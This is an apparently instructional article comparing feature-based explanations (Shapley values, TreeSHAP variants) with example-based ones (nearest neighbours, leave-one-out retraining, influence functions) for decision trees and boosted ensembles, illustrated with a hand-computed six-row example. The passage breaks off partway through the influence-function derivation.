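# Example-Based and Feature-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Models, and Why Decision Trees Resist Influence Methods

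## Explaining a prediction by its features or by its training examples

In supervised machine learning, an algorithm fits a model to past cases whose outcomes are known. The cases are usually stored in a table. Each row is a training example, such as a house sold last year. One column holds the target, or label, which is the quantity to predict (here the sale price). The other columns hold the input features, such as floor area, age, and distance to the station. After training, the model takes the features of a new case and returns a prediction.

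A feature-based explanation of that prediction describes the effects of the table's columns, such as how the large floor area raised the estimate for this house and the busy road lowered it. An example-based explanation instead identifies the rows, or particular sales, that made the estimate high.

The best-known method for scoring training examples is the influence function, which estimates how a prediction would have changed if one example had been missing. It suits models whose parameters change smoothly as the weight of a training example changes. Decision trees, which send a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, do not change smoothly in this way. This is a problem for people who work with tables, because they rely heavily on trees. Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, called ensembles of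 trees "probably the most widely used model family in industry".

The six-point example, a table of six rows, is enough to show most of what happens. It has two binary features, A and B, and a numerical target y. The prediction to explain is for a case T, whose target is still unknown.

| Example | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| P3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| P4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
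| P5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| P6 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| T | 1 | 0 | ? |

### What stays fixed and what varies

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The analyst computes these scores after training, by changing the input and measuring how the prediction changes. In occlusion, an early method for images, the analyst covers a patch with a grey square, runs the model again, and uses the change in the prediction as the patch's score. Sharchilev and colleagues note that most explanation methods treat the model as a fixed function of its inputs.

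To measure influence, the analyst keeps the input fixed and changes the model. This means removing a training example or changing its weight, refitting the model, and comparing the new prediction with the old one. An instance attribution method scores every training example by its contribution to one prediction. Many authors call this "data attribution" or "data valuation".

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that attributing a prediction to features and attributing it to training examples differ mainly in perspective and share techniques. They match occlusion with deleting one training example and retraining. SHAP, which uses a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff (the Shapley value), corresponds to Data Shapley, which applies the same rule to training examples. LIME, which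 fits a small linear model to the outputs for perturbed copies of one input, corresponds to the datamodel, a linear model that predicts an output from which examples were used in training.

Occluding a feature and deleting a training row are similar algebraically, but less so in practice. Occluding a feature requires only the finished model, which returns an output for any input at once, while deleting a row requires the whole training procedure. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the model architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed can change an example's influence, sometimes a great deal. An influence score therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, so two identical finished models could have different scores if they were trained differently.

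Both kinds of explanation can take the form of a sum. Write $f(x)$ for the prediction on input $x$, with $d$ features and $n$ training examples. Feature scores add up to the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1(x) + \dots + \phi_d(x)$$

Here $\phi_0$ is a baseline, commonly the average prediction, and $\phi_k(x)$ is the score of feature $k$. Example weights multiply the training targets $y_i$, and the products add up to the same number:

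$$f(x) = w_1(x)\,y_1 + \dots + w_n(x)\,y_n$$

Dong, Boström and colleagues draw this parallel in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and suggest that the weights are most useful where the features are hard to interpret. The simplest model with such weights is k-nearest neighbours, which for a numerical target averages the targets of the $k$ training examples closest to the input. Each of those examples has weight $1/k$ and every other example has weight zero. Tree ensembles also have exact weights, so *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (2023) treats them as a weighted, adaptive form of nearest neighbours.

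Most other models don't provide such weights directly. To get weights for an image network, Dong and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour classifier to the network's internal representation of each picture, so strictly speaking the weights explain that classifier rather than the network.

Computing either sum requires no retraining. Both sums describe the trained model, so a large weight $w_i(x)$ does not show what the prediction would have been if the model had been trained without example $i$.

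### The family of example-based explanations

Surveys categorize explanations slightly differently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides them into function-based explanations, in which a simpler model such as a set of if-then rules stands in for the original; feature attributions; and example-based explanations. *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same categories but calls the first "model-based". Subhash and colleagues describe example-based methods as selecting representative samples from a dataset. This description is too narrow, because the training example that most affects a prediction may be very unrepresentative. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) avoids this problem by defining an explanation as example-based if it presents the user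 with a data point or part of one.

The simplest example-based explanation is a similar example, usually the input's nearest neighbour in the training set. Which example is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Poché and colleagues explain that distance between raw features reflects the data more than the model, so researchers often measure it inside the model, such as between activations in a neural network's last hidden layer. Users can still misread the result. If two objects are both red and round, a user may think the model relies on colour when it relies on shape.

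Prototypes are examples that represent a dataset or class well, and criticisms are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Together they summarise the data but, as Dong and colleagues object, they do not attribute any individual prediction to particular examples.

A counterfactual example is an input close to the original for which the model returns a different output. For a rejected loan applicant, it could be the same applicant with a slightly higher income, whom the model would have accepted. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal case as the closest possible world with the other outcome, but adds that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one. Most methods generate the altered input artificially. An analyst who wants a real case can instead look for the nearest training example on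 which the model gives a different prediction, but where data are sparse, that example may be far away and differ in many features.

Counterfactual examples belong with feature attribution methods because the analyst changes the input and leaves the model fixed, although each example looks like a row of the data table. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, connect the two by computing feature scores from sets of counterfactual examples. Their results also show that explanations of the same fixed model can differ widely. On two standard datasets about income and credit, they found more counterfactual examples by changing features that LIME or SHAP ranked outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. In a hospital admission problem with more than 200 features, the highest-ranked features were the patient's chief complaint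 under LIME, demographic features under SHAP, and triage features under a counterfactual method.

The last format is influential training examples, the rows whose removal would most change the model or one of its predictions. It is the only format above that concerns a different training set. People use the word "counterfactual" both for questions about the input of a fixed model, such as "What if this applicant had earned more?", and for questions about a model that nobody has trained yet, such as "What if this applicant's neighbour had not been in the training data?"

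### Similarity and influence

The training examples that most influence a prediction need not resemble the input or share its predicted class, though users can easily mistake them for precedents, meaning similar cases with the same outcome. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested how badly that reading can fail by applying an "identical class test" to fourteen ways of scoring a training example's relevance to a test input. A method passes if its top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicts for the input. It fails if, for example, it explains a prediction of "cat" with a similar picture labelled "dog".

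A method that compares gradients had the best average score, 0.996. The gradient of an example's loss determines the direction and size of the change that example would make to the model's parameters in training. The method takes the cosine between the gradients of the test input and the training example. The cosine between last-layer activations scored 0.888. The influence function scored 0.372, so on average its top choice came from the wrong class more than half the time.

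Much of the trouble seems to come from the size of the gradients. Poché and colleagues note that the influence function gives more influence to points with high training loss, so outliers can dominate. Results from Hanawa and colleagues fit this account. A rescaled version of the influence function, which removes the effect of size, scored 0.779. The dot product of the gradients scored 0.701, while their cosine scored 0.996.

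Hanawa and colleagues designed the test for explanations by similarity, so none of this counts against the influence function as a measure of influence. An example from another class may well have affected the model more than any similar example did. Their model randomisation test supports this. It checks whether a method ranks the training examples differently for a trained model than for a randomly initialised one, as any method that depends on the model should. The influence function passed, but distance between raw inputs failed because it doesn't depend on the model.

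Hammoudeh and Lowd give an older and simpler illustration, in which one stray point at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$ is added to a set of points along the line $y = 2x$. Ordinary least squares then produces a line almost at right angles to the original, and it predicts all the targets poorly. The stray point resembles none of the others, yet it greatly influences the predictions for them. Influence scores can still be a good basis for example-based explanations, as Schoenegger and Roth (2026) propose for text in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, but the user has to read them as a measure of what shaped the model.

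### Loss, parameters and leave-one-out retraining

Measuring influence requires a measure of error. A loss function $\ell(y, \hat{y})$ gives the penalty for predicting $\hat{y}$ when the true target is $y$. For numerical targets, the usual choice is the squared error, $(y - \hat{y})^2$. The empirical risk is the average loss over the training set as a function of the model's parameters, and training typically means searching for parameters that make it small.

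The number of parameters in a parametric model does not depend on the training data. A linear regression on two features, for example, always has three. Neural networks are also parametric, but have far more parameters. In a non-parametric model, the data determine the model's form as well as the numbers in it. A nearest-neighbour model keeps the entire training set. In a tree, both the number of leaves and the meaning of each leaf depend on the training rows. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes boosted trees as discrete, tree-structured and non-parametric, and gives this as the reason that methods built for smooth parametric models do not apply to them directly.

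Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining applies to everything. Delete training example $i$, train again from scratch, and compare the loss on the target case before and after:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = \ell\big(y_T, f_{-i}(x_T)\big) - \ell\big(y_T, f(x_T)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model trained on all the data and $f_{-i}$ is the model trained without example $i$. If removing the example raises the loss, the score is positive and the example is called a proponent. If removing it lowers the loss, the score is negative and the example is called an opponent. Sharchilev and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their scores have the opposite sign. When the true target is unknown, as with T, one can measure the change in the prediction instead.

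The idea goes back to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression, where it was called case deletion diagnostics. Its drawback is that scoring all $n$ training examples requires $n + 1$ rounds of training, even when training is deterministic. If training involves chance, two models trained on the same data can make different predictions, so the analyst has to average over repeated runs to separate the effect of the deleted example from the noise. Hammoudeh and Lowd put the number of models needed for a single example on the order of $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the acceptable standard deviation of the estimate, so halving $\sigma$ requires four times as much training.

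### Trees, forests and boosted trees

A regression tree predicts a number by applying a sequence of tests to the features, each of the form "is feature $j$ at most $t$?". The results lead to a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same output, the leaf value. The prediction is therefore piecewise constant, staying flat within a leaf and jumping at its border. A tree is defined by its leaf values and its structure, which consists of the feature and threshold at each node. The structure determines which training examples share a leaf.

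The standard training algorithm builds the structure from the top down. The documentation of the software library scikit-learn, in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, gives the rule. At a node with $n$ training examples, the algorithm tries every available feature and threshold, and for each candidate computes

$$G = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n} H_{\text{left}} + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n} H_{\text{right}}$$

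where $H$ is the impurity of a group of examples. With squared error, $H$ is the average squared distance of the targets from their group mean. The algorithm keeps the candidate with the smallest $G$, divides the examples accordingly, and repeats the procedure on each side until it reaches a limit on depth or on the number of examples in a node. The value of each leaf is the mean target of the training examples in it.

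This search is greedy because it chooses the best split available at each node and never revises it. The resulting tree may not be the best one overall. Finding the best tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", which in practice means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows, so software uses the greedy search instead.

A random forest is an average of many trees. The training algorithm makes the trees differ by chance: it grows each of them on rows that it draws at random from the training set, with replacement, and it randomises the choice of features as well. In the notation of Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, a forest of $s$ trees predicts

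$$F(x) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{t=1}^{s} T_t(x)$$

where $T_t(x)$ is the output of tree $t$. No tree in a forest depends on any other, so one could grow them all at the same time.

Gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT) form an ensemble that has to grow in sequence, because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Brophy and colleagues write the recipe as follows. The model starts from a constant $f_0$, typically the mean of the training targets. At step $t$ the algorithm computes, for every training example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction. It then fits a regression tree $m_t$ to the negatives of those derivatives, which point in the direction that would lower the loss, and adds the tree to the model:

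$$f_t(x) = f_{t-1}(x) + m_t(x)$$

The leaf values of $m_t$ already include the learning rate $\eta$, a factor that shrinks each tree's correction. With squared error (halved to cancel a factor of two), the negative derivative is the residual, which is the target minus the current prediction. Each leaf then holds $\eta$ times the mean residual of its training examples, provided that the algorithm does not penalize large leaf values.

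### Fitting the six-point example by hand

The first example is a single tree that may make only one split. The six targets have mean 4.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 71.5. Both features are binary, so the algorithm has two candidate splits to compare. The table gives total squared errors. Dividing them by six gives $G$ and doesn't change their order.

| Split on | Targets where the feature is 0 | Targets where it is 1 | Leaf means | Squared error |
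|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 3 | 4, 8, 10 | 5/3 and 22/3 | 4.67 + 18.67 = 23.33 |
| B | 0, 2, 4 | 3, 8, 10 | 2 and 7 | 8 + 26 = 34 |

The split on A wins. T has A = 1, so this one-split tree predicts 22/3 for it, or about 7.33.

This prediction can be written as a sum over features or over training examples. The tree never uses B, so B scores zero and A accounts for the whole difference from the baseline: 4.5 + 2.83 + 0 = 7.33. In the sum over examples, P4, P5 and P6 each have weight 1/3, which gives (4 + 8 + 10)/3 = 7.33. P1, P2 and P3 have weight zero, although their targets were used in the comparison of 23.33 with 34 that put the split on A.

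LOO retraining can also be done by hand. Without P4, the split on A still beats the split on B (6.67 against 28), T's leaf contains 8 and 10, and the prediction rises to 9. Suppose T's true target is 5. Removing P4 then raises the squared error for T from 5.44 to 16, so P4 is a proponent with a score of 10.56. Removing P6 instead leaves the split on A but lowers the prediction to 6 and the squared error to 1, so P6 is an opponent with a score of −4.44.

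Two training examples can be equally similar to T but differ in their influence on its prediction. P5 and P6 have identical features, so any distance between features places them equally far from T. Yet deleting P5 lowers the prediction for T by 1/3, while deleting P6 lowers it by 4/3.

A GBDT with two trees, each limited to one split, and a learning rate of 1/2 starts by predicting 4.5 for every example. The residuals are the targets minus 4.5, and subtracting a constant from every target does not change which split is best, so the first tree splits on A. The mean residual is −17/6 where A = 0 and 17/6 where A = 1. The learning rate halves these means to give leaf values of −17/12 and 17/12, which move the predictions to 3.08 and 5.92.

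| Example | y | Residual at the start | Prediction after tree 1 | Residual after tree 1 | Prediction after tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | −4.5 | 3.08 | −3.08 | 2.07 |
| P2 | 2 | −2.5 | 3.08 | −1.08 | 2.07 |
| P3 | 3 | −1.5 | 3.08 | −0.08 | 4.10 |
| P4 | 4 | −0.5 | 5.92 | −1.92 | 4.90 |
| P5 | 8 | 3.5 | 5.92 | 2.08 | 6.93 |
| P6 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.92 | 4.08 | 6.93 |

The second tree is fitted to the new residuals and splits on B, which leaves a squared error of 10.70. Another split on A would leave 23.33, because the first tree has already accounted for part of what A can explain. The examples with B = 0 are P1, P2 and P4. Their mean residual is −73/36, which the learning rate halves to give a leaf value of −73/72. The other leaf has the value 73/72.

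T has A = 1 and B = 0, so its prediction is

$$4.5 + \frac{17}{12} - \frac{73}{72} = \frac{353}{72} \approx 4.90$$

The one-split tree's prediction for T averaged only three targets. The booster's prediction depends on all six, first through the starting mean and again through the residuals, because each residual that the second tree averages already includes the first tree's output.

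## Feature attribution for trees: Shapley values and TreeSHAP

Feature attribution works on finished trees, so it doesn't matter how they would change with different training data. The properties that make influence functions hard to apply to trees are useful here. A tree has a finite number of leaves, each with a single value, so an algorithm can go through them one at a time and add up the results without taking derivatives.

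### The Shapley value of a feature

The Shapley value, the payoff-sharing rule behind SHAP, is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it for cooperative games in 1953. In feature attribution the players are the $d$ features, which form the set $N$. The payoff $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when only the features in the subset $S$ are available. With no features the payoff is the baseline $v(\emptyset)$, and with all of them it is the actual prediction $v(N)$. The score of feature $i$ is

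$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction that feature $i$ makes when the features are added in a random order.

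*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) lists the four properties that uniquely determine this rule. The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. A feature that never changes $v$ scores zero, and two features that always change it equally get the same score. The scores are also linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. Linearity lets an analyst explain an ensemble by scoring each tree separately and adding the scores.

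Averaging over all orders matters because a single order can give a feature a lower score when its effect grows. The earlier Saabas method used one order. It followed the input down the tree and credited each feature with the change in the mean prediction at its split. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) demonstrates the problem with two small models of disease risk. The first outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. The second adds 10 for any patient with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first instead of fever. For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas score of cough falls from 40 to 25, although cough has a larger effect in the second model. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

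For the one-split tree, only four payoffs are needed. Without A the prediction is the average of the two leaves, 4.5, whether or not B is available. With A it is 22/3. So A adds 17/6 in both orders and B adds nothing:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{17}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{17}{6} = \tfrac{17}{6}, \qquad \phi_B = 0$$

The Shapley values for the two-tree booster follow by linearity. Its first tree uses only A and contributes 17/12, or about +1.42, to A's score. Its second tree uses only B and contributes −73/72, or about −1.01, to B's score. These contributions and the baseline of 4.5 add up to the prediction of 353/72.

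Two features have four subsets, but each further feature doubles the number, so 30 features have more than a billion. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general. An analyst can sample some of the orders instead, but the estimates are noisy. For a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, the same paper reports that low-noise estimates take almost two days of processor time. Exact methods exist only for models with a convenient structure. These include trees and, according to the overview in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), linear models and Gaussian processes.

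### How TreeSHAP follows every subset at once

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, starts from a rule for computing $v(S)$ on a tree. The rule passes the input down from the root. At a node that splits on a feature in $S$, it follows the branch that the input's value selects. At any other node, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of the node's training examples that went that way. Software stores the number of training examples at each node with the tree, so the rule does not need the training data.

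Repeating this for every subset would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead visits each leaf once and computes that leaf's contribution to all the subsets together.

The one-split tree is too simple to show this, so we add a second level. The tree now splits on A and then, on each side, on B. Its four leaves have the values 1, 3, 4 and 9, and T lands in the leaf with value 4, which contains only P4.

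Let $c$ be a leaf's value times the share of all training examples in it. This is what the leaf contributes to $v(\emptyset)$. If a feature on the path becomes available, the averaging at its splits stops. Either the input fails one of that feature's tests and the leaf's contribution drops to zero, or the input passes them all and the contribution grows, because the whole input now goes down a branch that previously received only a share of it. Write $q_i$ for this multiplier, which is 0 in the first case and 1 divided by the product of those shares in the second. The leaf then contributes

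$$c \prod_{i \in S} q_i$$

to $v(S)$. In T's own leaf, $c = 4/6 = 2/3$. Half the examples have A = 1, so $q_A = 2$. One third of those have B = 0, so $q_B = 3$. With both features available the contribution is $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 2 \cdot 3 = 4$, the leaf's full value.

The Shapley formula gives the same weight to all subsets of the same size, so the algorithm only needs the total for each size. Multiplying out $(1 + q_A y)(1 + q_B y)$ gives these totals as the coefficients of $1$, $y$ and $y^2$. A path with $k$ distinct features has $2^k$ subsets but only $k + 1$ coefficients, so the computation no longer grows exponentially with $k$.

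On the way down, TreeSHAP extends its list of totals with each new feature. At the leaf it removes one feature at a time to calculate that feature's score. If $e_s$ is the total for size $s$ after removing feature $i$, the leaf adds

$$c\,(q_i - 1) \sum_{s=0}^{k-1} \frac{s!\,(k-s-1)!}{k!}\, e_s$$

to $\phi_i$. For A in T's leaf, removing A leaves $1 + 3y$, so the sum is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3 = 2$ and the leaf adds $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = \tfrac{4}{3}$. The table does the same for every leaf.

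| Leaf | Value | Share of examples | $q_A$ | $q_B$ | Added to A | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 3/2 | −5/12 | 1/12 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 4 | 1/6 | 2 | 3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 9 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 3/2 | −9/2 |
| Total | | | | | 13/6 | −8/3 |

The totals are exact, since 4.5 + 13/6 − 8/3 equals the prediction of 4. Leaves that T never reaches strongly affect the attributions. The largest single entry comes from one of them, the leaf with value 9, which T would have some chance of reaching if B were unavailable.

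TreeSHAP runs in time of order $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. Lundberg, Erion and Lee used it to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

### Path-dependent and interventional scores

The version above is path-dependent because it fills in missing features using the example counts along the tree's paths. The interventional version uses a background dataset, often a sample of the training rows. It replaces the missing features with values from each background row, runs the model, and averages the outputs. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) call this version Background SHAP in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*.

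Laberge and Pequignot proved why this version is also fast. Take one background row and one leaf. The mixture reaches the leaf only if it takes from the input every feature whose tests only the input passes, and from the background row every feature whose tests only that row passes. Let there be $a$ features of the first kind and $b$ of the second. Among the subsets of these $a + b$ features, exactly one reaches the leaf, so the sum collapses. With leaf value $w$, each feature that only the input passes gains

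$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,w$$

and each feature that only the background row passes loses

$$\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,w$$

If both fail the same test, or one feature would have to come from both rows, the leaf contributes nothing.

With the six points as background, the two versions give the same scores for the one-split tree and the booster, because no tree there uses more than one feature. They give different scores for the two-level tree. Path-dependent scores can also differ between trees that compute the same function, a known defect that Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. The two-level tree shows this defect when it is rebuilt with B at the root and A below, which leaves its leaves and its prediction for every input unchanged.

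| How the missing feature is filled in | $v(\{A\})$ | $v(\{B\})$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, A at the root | 7.33 | 2.50 | 2.17 | −2.67 |
| Path-dependent, B at the root | 6.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −2.50 |
| Interventional, either tree | 6.50 | 2.50 | 1.75 | −2.25 |
| Average over the examples that match T | 7.33 | 2.00 | 2.42 | −2.92 |

The last row is the true conditional expectation, which the path-dependent version approximates. For each tree, the path-dependent version computes one of the two payoffs correctly. The interventional scores depend only on the function and the background data, so they are the better choice for explaining what the model computes.

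### Faster algorithms in 2025 and 2026

The main drawback of interventional scores has been that they are slow to compute, because the standard software compares every row being explained with every background row. Some newer algorithms process the background data once and reuse the result. Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF does this by translating each leaf into a Boolean formula. It explained 3 million rows against 5 million background rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the fastest earlier method on any hardware took 44 minutes.

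WOODELF's preparation time grows as $3^D$ with tree depth $D$, which rules out deep trees. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced this to roughly $2^D$ and reached depth 21 on a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory. On a fraud detection dataset with trees of depth 12, it cut preparation time from 58 minutes to less than two.

For path-dependent scores, the difficulty has been rounding error. An algorithm called Linear TreeShap lowered the cost per tree from $LD^2$ to $LD$, but Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found that its numerical error could be $10^{15}$ times that of their own stable method. Quadrature-TreeSHAP extends the same approach as theirs. Suppose each of the other features is available with probability $p$. The expected effect of adding feature $i$ is then a polynomial in $p$, and its average over $p$ from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. For A in T's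 leaf this gives

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\int_0^1 (1 + 2p)\,dp = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

as before. Eight fixed values of $p$ were enough to reach the limit of machine precision, and the method ran up to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a processor. The developers of XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, have merged it for the release after version 3.2.0. A method with a similar name, *QuadraSHAP* (2026), was two to four times as fast as Linear TreeShap on five text classification datasets.

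This work makes computing the sums faster and more accurate, but it leaves open whether $v(S)$ is the right quantity to use. Most objections to Shapley values concern that choice of $v(S)$.

### Dependence on the baseline

The proof SHAP's supporters often cite, that only one rule has the four properties, applies once $v$ is fixed, but there are many ways to define $v$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the resulting differences make the uniqueness result "meaningless". *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the example of a model that recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is male and good at lifting. For an applicant who is both, the scores that four published methods gave to "male" ranged from 0.028 to 0.375.

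Merrick and Taly respond by treating a score as the answer to a contrastive question. In the two-level tree, T's prediction is 3 higher than P1's, and all of the difference is due to A because the two cases have the same B. T's prediction is 5 lower than P6's, and all of that difference is due to B. Both answers are correct. The interventional scores of 1.75 and −2.25 average such comparisons over all six points, which makes sense only if the user wants to compare T with a typical training example. A rejected loan applicant might prefer a comparison with accepted applicants.

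This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it gives more responsibility to whoever reports the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a checklist on which authors state their baseline and how they filled in missing features.

### Credit for features that the model does not use

With true conditional expectations, a feature can get a nonzero score even if the model doesn't use it. The one-split tree never tests B, but two of the three examples with B = 0 also have A = 0, so learning that B = 0 lowers the expected prediction from 4.5 to 32/9. B then gets a score of −17/36, or about −0.47, and A's score rises by 17/36.

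Sundararajan and Najmi found that in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the other seven all received nonzero scores. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a forbidden feature. Conditional scores can also make a model look less biased than it is. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that considers only whether the applicant is male, yet sex and lifting ability each receive a conditional score of 0.05.

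The interventional version fixes this by breaking the correlation, so B scores zero. B also scores zero in path-dependent TreeSHAP, which ignores any feature that the trees never split on. But breaking the correlation can produce impossible inputs, such as a large house with the number of rooms of a small one. Li and colleagues cite work arguing that scores based on such inputs are unreliable and open to manipulation. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes conditional Shapley values to avoid misleading interventional scores when features depend strongly on each other.

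The two camps are partly answering different questions. Conditional scores describe what each feature's value reveals about the prediction, including through other features, while interventional scores describe how the function responds to its inputs. Interventional scores are the relevant ones for an audit of which inputs a model uses, and the impossible combinations of feature values they can involve are a reason to choose the background rows carefully.

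### Rankings of correlated features

Even if a feature's score is correct for one model, it may change when the model is retrained. If two features carry nearly the same information, the first boosted tree splits on one of them by chance. That feature then accounts for most of the shared signal, so later trees gain little from splitting on the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

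Caraker and colleagues also gave a machine-checked proof that no method can avoid the problem for a single model. If two equally good models rely on a pair of correlated features in opposite orders of importance, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it cannot be stable. The only way to avoid this is to leave the pair unranked. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1% and treats interchangeable features as tied. The average suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data. But a bank explaining one decision still needs the scores of the model that made it, because the retrained models may have used the features differently.

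Even without retraining, a set of $d$ scores also loses much of the detail in the $2^d$ payoffs it summarises. Li and colleagues proved that, with more than three features, there are always two groups of features for which no linear scoring method, including the Shapley value, can reliably determine which group does more to raise the prediction relative to the features left out. Their nonlinear alternative produced better rankings in tests that add or remove features in ranked order.

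### Attribution and causation

"Interventional" here means that the analyst changes the model's inputs, not anything in the world. If A recorded whether a patient takes a drug, the score of 17/6 would not mean that prescribing the drug raises the outcome. Patients who take it may differ in other ways, and the tree would predict just as well if those differences, rather than the drug, caused the higher outcomes.

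*cc-Shapley* (2026) illustrates this with a model of diabetes risk in which eating a carbohydrate-rich breakfast has a negative score. Suppression, where a feature improves a prediction by correcting for another, is a more plausible explanation than the breakfast protecting against diabetes. For instance, a high blood sugar reading is less alarming after such a breakfast. A reader who sees only the scores might still infer a protective effect, because telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how breakfast affects blood sugar.

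Several researchers have responded by building causal structure into the scores. *Causal SHAP* (2025) lists earlier attempts, including asymmetric and causal Shapley values, and adds a method that first infers a causal graph from the data. Its results are only as reliable as that graph. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. Ordinary Shapley values need no such assumptions to describe the model, but they give no grounds for advising a patient.

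### Equal scores from different training data

Feature scores also don't show which training data produced the model's rule. Suppose P5 and P6 both had the target 9, instead of 8 and 10. The split on A would still have the lower squared error, 21.33 against 32, and the leaf values would still be 5/3 and 22/3. The result would be the same one-split tree, with the same scores of 17/6 for A and 0 for B.

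However, deleting P6 and refitting lowers the prediction for T by 4/3 with the original targets and by only 5/6 with the altered targets. No score computed from the finished tree and its inputs can show this difference, because both training sets produce the same tree.

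## Influence functions and the assumptions behind them

Leave-one-out retraining would reveal the difference between those two training sets. The influence function estimates the result of that retraining from a single trained model. The method comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual data points can shift an estimate. Its early users worked with very small datasets, such as the 24 rows in Cook and Weisberg's 1980 experiments. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to image classifiers with up to 55,000 training examples, and most later work on influence functions for neural networks builds on their version.

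### Deriving the formula

Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. Any penalty on large parameters counts as part of this loss. The empirical risk is the average

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\theta)$$

and training returns the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise it. Now give example $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the new parameters $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L_i(\theta)$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to deleting it.

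At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L_i(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Koh and Liang expand the left-hand side around the old parameters. With $\Delta = \hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$ and the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, this gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla L_i(\hat\theta) + \big[H + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L_i(\hat\theta)\big]\Delta \approx 0$$

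The expansion assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and that $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ approaches $\hat\theta$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, instead of jumping to a distant solution.

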